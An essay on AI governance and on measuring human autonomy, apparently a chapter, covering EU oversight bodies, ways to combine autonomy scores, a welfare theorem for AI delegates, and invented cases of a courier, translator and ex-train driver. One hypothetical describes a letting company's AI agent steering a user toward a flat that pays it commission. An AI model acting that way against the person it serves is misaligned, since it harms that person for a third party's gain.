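*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This shows that the Commission can demand an explanation. It would be stronger evidence of influence if a company changed or withheld a model because of the Commission's questions.

European officials also depend on outsiders to understand what they regulate. On 16 November, two groups that advise the Commission, one on science and one on ethics, published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that existing safeguards are no longer enough and that risky, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses of AI need stronger testing and human oversight. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate models independently of the companies that make them. In Chin and colleagues' terms,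 independent evaluation would repair the sensing part of the control loop, because a regulator that relies on a company's own tests can learn only what the company measured.

DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) asks whose agency the advisers mean. The question is fair because better evaluation would give European institutions more influence over AI companies without necessarily giving European citizens more influence over those institutions. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* describes two bodies the Commission has set up to bring in outside views. A Scientific Panel of 60 experts advises on general-purpose models, and an Advisory Forum includes companies, academics and civil society groups. The Forum has chosen one co-chair to represent commercial views and another for non-commercial views. Both bodies can only advise,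 so neither is a decisive coalition, though they may influence which problems reach the officials who decide.

The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that national leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin in November, with contributions from the head of the French AI company Mistral and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and will return to the subject on 5 February 2027. On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Hungary had earlier suggested putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories that develop advanced models. These evaluators would have more control if they could delay a release rather than only report on it, and more still if the company could not choose or dismiss them.

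## How to combine the three in one assessment

An assessor who has tested all three kinds of autonomy in the courier's case has three separate findings. A regulator or a union may want a single figure to see whether couriers are gaining or losing autonomy overall, but that figure makes sense only if the three can be added together.

### What a single score assumes

Suppose each kind of autonomy gets a score from 1 to 10. The courier scores 9 for perceived choice, 3 for practical power and 1 for control over systems. A colleague scores 5, 5 and 3. Both have an arithmetic mean of about 4.33. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is 3 for the courier and about 4.2 for the colleague.

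With the arithmetic mean, a point gained in one kind of autonomy fully offsets a point lost in another, so the courier's strong sense of choosing makes up for having almost no say. With the geometric mean, an extra point counts for less where a person already scores high. Raising the courier's control from 1 to 2 would add 0.78 to her geometric mean, while raising her perceived choice from 9 to 10 would add only 0.11. A still stricter rule uses only the lowest score, so no kind can offset another, and the two couriers score 1 and 3.

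Development economists have argued about this choice for years. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that the index switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010 because the old formula treated the three as perfect substitutes. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, calculated that the new formula implied a value for an extra year of life of $0.50 in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. He doubted that anyone had intended these valuations.

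In *On Human Development Indicators*, Fleurbaey (2018) defends the geometric mean, arguing that an extra year of life is worth more to a person who can live it in good conditions. He would give priority to the worst off in a separate step, when the assessor compares people with one another. The same problem arises with autonomy, since one more point of perceived choice raises the combined score by 0.11 for the courier but by 0.32 for someone who scores 9 on everything. Although the geometric mean was chosen to expose powerlessness, it also gives less weight to how powerless people experience their lives, unless the assessor adds that separate step.

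The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. If scores ran from 0 to 9 instead, the courier would have 8, 2 and 0, and her geometric mean would be zero. Fleurbaey advises reserving zero for a condition so bad that nothing else could make up for it. Such a condition is hard to identify for control over systems, since most people have very little and many live well.

These difficulties are a reason to report the three scores side by side, as a *profile*. The chairs of an OECD expert group similarly concluded that no single metric can measure the health of a country. A profile also shows which kind of autonomy a person lacks, and therefore which remedy they need. Savings, for example, won't give the courier a say in the pay formula.

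Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, makes a good argument for including a total. He points out that anyone who makes consistent decisions from separate figures is already ranking them, and that leaving out the total only hides the ranking. He wants each profile to come with several summary numbers, one for each major view of what matters, because a society that disagrees about justice can't agree on one set of weights. Adding these numbers is sensible when someone has to choose between policies, but the profile is enough to describe one person's situation.

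### Perrier's theorem about markets and autonomy

Economists call an arrangement *Pareto efficient* if no change could make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. This test doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's. According to the First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics, competitive markets reach such an arrangement under certain conditions, one of which is that everything that affects people's welfare has a price.

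The usual theorem assumes that people choose and machines are tools. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, extends it to AI systems that choose for people or influence what they want. A person's welfare becomes

W(x, r, s)

where x is the goods she has, r is her autonomy rights and s is the state of the institutions around her. For the courier, x includes her food and rent, r might include a right to decline jobs, and s includes the law on what AI agents may do.

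An AI delegate has its own objective, U, and the gap between the two is D = U − W. Suppose the courier's agent passes her search for a flat to a second agent, which a letting company runs. All three rate two flats on the same scale:

| | Her welfare | Her agent's rating | Letting agent's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat near her work | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Flat that pays a commission | 5 | 6 | 9 |

For the commission flat, the rating from the courier's agent is 1 above her welfare and the letting agent's rating is 3 above that, so the total gap is 4. For the flat near work, the differences are −1 and −3, so the total gap is −4. The differences add up to the total gap only if each agent is compared with whoever instructed it. Comparing both agents with the courier would give 1 + 4 = 5 for the commission flat, because it counts the first difference twice.

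Her own agent would still have picked the flat near work, because 7 is higher than 6. The letting agent picks the other one, and she loses 3. Perrier proves that such a loss can't exceed the difference between the gaps for the chosen option and the best one, here 4 − (−4) = 8. So an agent that overrates every flat by the same amount causes no such loss. Testing each agent in a chain separately could miss the problem, since her own agent would have passed.

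Perrier's theorem has seven conditions:

| Condition | How it might fail for the courier |
|---|---|
| A rule settles in advance whose welfare counts | The law is unclear about whether an AI system's welfare counts |
| Every right that matters has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection | No rule covers her record of customer ratings |
| Delegates serve their principals, or a charge corrects their choices | The letting agent keeps its commission |
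| Nobody can manipulate others' beliefs or wants without paying or facing rules | The app's prompts train her to want late shifts |
| Buyers can verify quality, origin and liability | AI-written reviews look genuine |
| Nobody can set prices, and people choose the best they can afford | The platform sets her pay |
| Welfare changes smoothly, and some small change could always improve it | Rarely a problem in practice |

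If all seven hold, no change within the existing institutions could help one person without hurting another. The proof follows the classical one. If such a change existed, the goods and rights it gave people would cost more in total, at current prices, than what they have now, because otherwise they would already have bought them. But in equilibrium the economy can't produce anything worth more at current prices than what it already produces, so the change is impossible.

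The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a market that fails to meet one of them may still be efficient. The evidence on employers' power over pay suggests that the sixth condition fails for many workers, and in those cases the theorem does not guarantee efficiency. It is more useful as a list of possible causes of inefficiency to check.

The theorem also leaves out most of what control over systems involves, because it compares only arrangements with the same institutions and ignores who can change those institutions. Suppose the law lets platforms close accounts without a hearing. A hearing would cost the platform 1 per courier, and each courier would pay 3 for it. Changing the law could benefit everyone, yet the market could still count as efficient under the theorem, because the law is part of s, which is held fixed. Perrier mentions that each person could in principle pay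 a personal price for the institutions they prefer, but then the demand for better institutions would depend partly on people's wealth.

Perrier's follow-up, also called *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), deals with redistribution. The Second Fundamental Theorem holds that society can reach any efficient arrangement by redistributing wealth and then letting markets operate, so fairness can be treated separately from efficiency. Perrier shows that this fails if people have autonomy rights that no amount of goods could replace, and if nobody assigns or protects those rights. A government could not then compensate people for a lost right with money. This follows almost directly from how he defines such rights, so the dispute is over which rights fit the definition. People accept money to give up some freedoms, such as the freedom to work for a competitor.

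Whether markets distribute opportunities efficiently can depend on how people value their options. Building on Sen's *Markets and Freedoms*, Tadenuma and Xu (2001) found in *The Fundamental Theorems of Welfare Economics in a Non-Welfaristic Approach* that markets do so if people rank one set of options above another only when its best option is better. The result may fail if people also value variety or options they won't take.

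### Three people before and after AI

The people and scores below are invented. Nadia manages an office, rents a flat and asks an AI assistant about nearly every decision. Tom is a freelance translator whose clients now use AI for most of their texts. Ruth drove trains in an imaginary country that has since automated its economy, and she now lives on a dividend the government pays every citizen.

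| Person and kind of autonomy | Before | After | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, perceived choice | 6 | 8 | Her reasons for recent decisions, given without looking at the chat |
| Nadia, practical power | 5 | 6 | Her savings, and how she manages a week without the assistant |
| Nadia, control | 3 | 2 | What her tenants' association has won, and how many tenants still belong |
| Tom, perceived choice | 7 | 6 | Separate answers about taking work and accepting the rates |
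| Tom, practical power | 6 | 3 | His best alternative client, and what happened when he last refused a job |
| Tom, control | 2 | 2 | Any terms that translators have changed together |
| Ruth, perceived choice | 5 | 8 | Why she spends her days as she does |
| Ruth, practical power | 4 | 7 | What she could live on if she refused a job, a landlord or an official |
| Ruth, control | 5 | 1 | Any change to the dividend that citizens forced on the government |

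Tom has lost autonomy however an assessor weights the three kinds, because none of his scores rose and two fell. Nadia feels freer and has somewhat more power to refuse, because the assistant explains her contracts and finds her alternatives. If she can't defend her decisions without the assistant, her 8 for perceived choice would still be valid, but it would be poor evidence of her own judgement.

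Whether Ruth's overall autonomy rises or falls depends on how the assessor combines the three scores. Her arithmetic mean rises from 4.7 to 5.3, while her geometric mean falls from 4.6 to 3.8. She has lost the control she had as a train driver, when her union could stop the country's freight, because nobody needs her labour now. Her 7 for practical power also doesn't show that she can turn down any employer but could hardly refuse an official who could suspend her dividend. If both kinds of refusal matter, the assessor should score them separately.

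### When one kind grows at another's expense

Nadia lost control partly because of the assistant that helped her. Forty tenants in her building used to negotiate rent increases together through an association, and got them down to 2%. Suppose a tenant whose AI agent negotiates separately gets an increase one percentage point below the association's, but each departure raises the association's increase by 0.1 points because the landlord has less to fear from a rent strike. The first tenant to leave would get an increase of 1.1%. If all forty left, the association's rate would be 6% and each tenant would get an increase of 5%.

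Leaving is always better for the individual. Even the last member, after the other 39 have gone, would pay 5.9% by staying and 5% by leaving. Although each agent acted in its owner's interest, every tenant now pays more than before.

The tenants could prevent this with a rule that nobody negotiates separately. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He imagined workers who would all benefit from a nine-hour day, although each would gain by working a tenth hour if the others stopped at nine. Mill, who distrusted most interference with individual choice, accepted that such workers might need a law to get what they all wanted.

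Such a rule can still leave some tenants worse off. A tenant whom the landlord particularly wants to keep might have paid nothing extra on her own, and the rule costs her two percentage points. Others may dislike having a committee speak for them. The best defence of the rule is that the tenants share control over it and can repeal it. That defence is weak if the same few people run the association every year, or if members can't find out what it agreed with the landlord. Before recommending a rule like this, an assessor should find out who would do better without it and whether the association could compensate them.

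### Which kind matters most

*Welfarists* judge arrangements only by how well people's lives go. Those who measure this by satisfaction will care most about perceived choice, and about the other two kinds only for their effects. Liberals in Berlin's tradition put practical power first. They value control over systems mainly as protection for individual freedom, and Berlin accepted that a tolerant despot might leave his subjects a good deal of it. Republicans such as Pettit put control first, because a freedom that someone else can withdraw at will isn't secure. None of these schools has an official set of weights, but invented ones show what is at stake:

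| View | Weights for perceived choice, practical power and control | Nadia | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfarist | 60%, 30%, 10% | 5.4 → 6.8 | 6.2 → 4.7 | 4.7 → 7.0 |
| Liberal | 10%, 60%, 30% | 4.5 → 5.0 | 4.9 → 3.0 | 4.4 → 5.3 |
| Republican | 10%, 40%, 50% | 4.1 → 4.2 | 4.1 → 2.8 | 4.6 → 4.1 |

Only Ruth's results are mixed. She gained 3 points on each of the first two kinds and lost 4 on control, so she comes out ahead overall unless control gets more than about 43% (three-sevenths) of the weight. Reporting that threshold is more honest than choosing weights for the reader. Conclusions often depend on the weights chosen. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* tested countries' improvements on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 and found that more than two-thirds did not hold up under the alternative weights it considered.

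Some members of each school would reject the whole exercise. A republican could say that a pleasant life doesn't make up for being at a government's mercy, and would require a minimum level of control instead of giving control a weight. Liberals who follow Mill care a great deal about whether people's judgements are their own, which none of the three scores measures directly. Welfarists who distrust adapted preferences would give less weight to satisfaction.

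A school's preferred measure can also give odd results in an automated economy. For libertarians, Fleurbaey suggests dividing a person's income after taxes and benefits by what she earns in the market. If Ruth gets a dividend of 30,000 and earns 3,000 selling pottery, her ratio is 11. A worker who earns 44,000 and keeps 33,000 after taxes has the same amount to spend but a ratio of 0.75. By that measure Ruth is far better off than the worker, though her government could take away most of her income.

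### Common errors

The most tempting mistake is to treat satisfaction as evidence of power. Ruth's government could truthfully report that its citizens feel freer than ever, and they would give the same answers the day before it cut the dividend. A less common mistake, but one that is just as wrong, is to conclude from Tom's complaints about his rates that he is powerless.

Formal rights are also easy to overrate. Tom's contracts let him decline any job. If he turned down ten jobs in the year before his clients adopted AI and none in the year after, he still has the right but can no longer afford to use it. Ruth can still vote, but if every party promises the same dividend and no court will hear a challenge to it, her vote gives her little control over her income. For each right on the list, an assessor should record when someone last used it, what they lost by using it and whether anything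 changed.

An overall average can hide the fact that some people are worse off. The nine scores for Nadia, Tom and Ruth add up to 43 both before and after AI, so their average stays at 4.8. But Tom is clearly worse off, and the group's total for control has fallen from 10 to 5.

Averaging each kind separately can also hide what Fleurbaey calls the accumulation of disadvantages. Suppose that in one town half the people score 8 on all three kinds and the other half score 2 on all three. In another town, half score 8, 2 and 8, and the other half score 2, 8 and 2. Every kind averages 5 in both towns, but in the first town the same people score low on all three.

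Switching to the geometric mean doesn't solve this. If an assessor takes each person's geometric mean and then the ordinary average across people, the first town scores 5 and the second only 4.1. The town with the concentrated losses looks better because this method penalises imbalance within a person's life but not inequality between people. Fleurbaey shows that a formula of this type gives a town a lower score for concentrated losses only if it penalises inequality between people more heavily than imbalance within one person's life. An assessor can also do without a formula and count the people who score below 3 on all three kinds, which would be half of the first town and nobody in the second.
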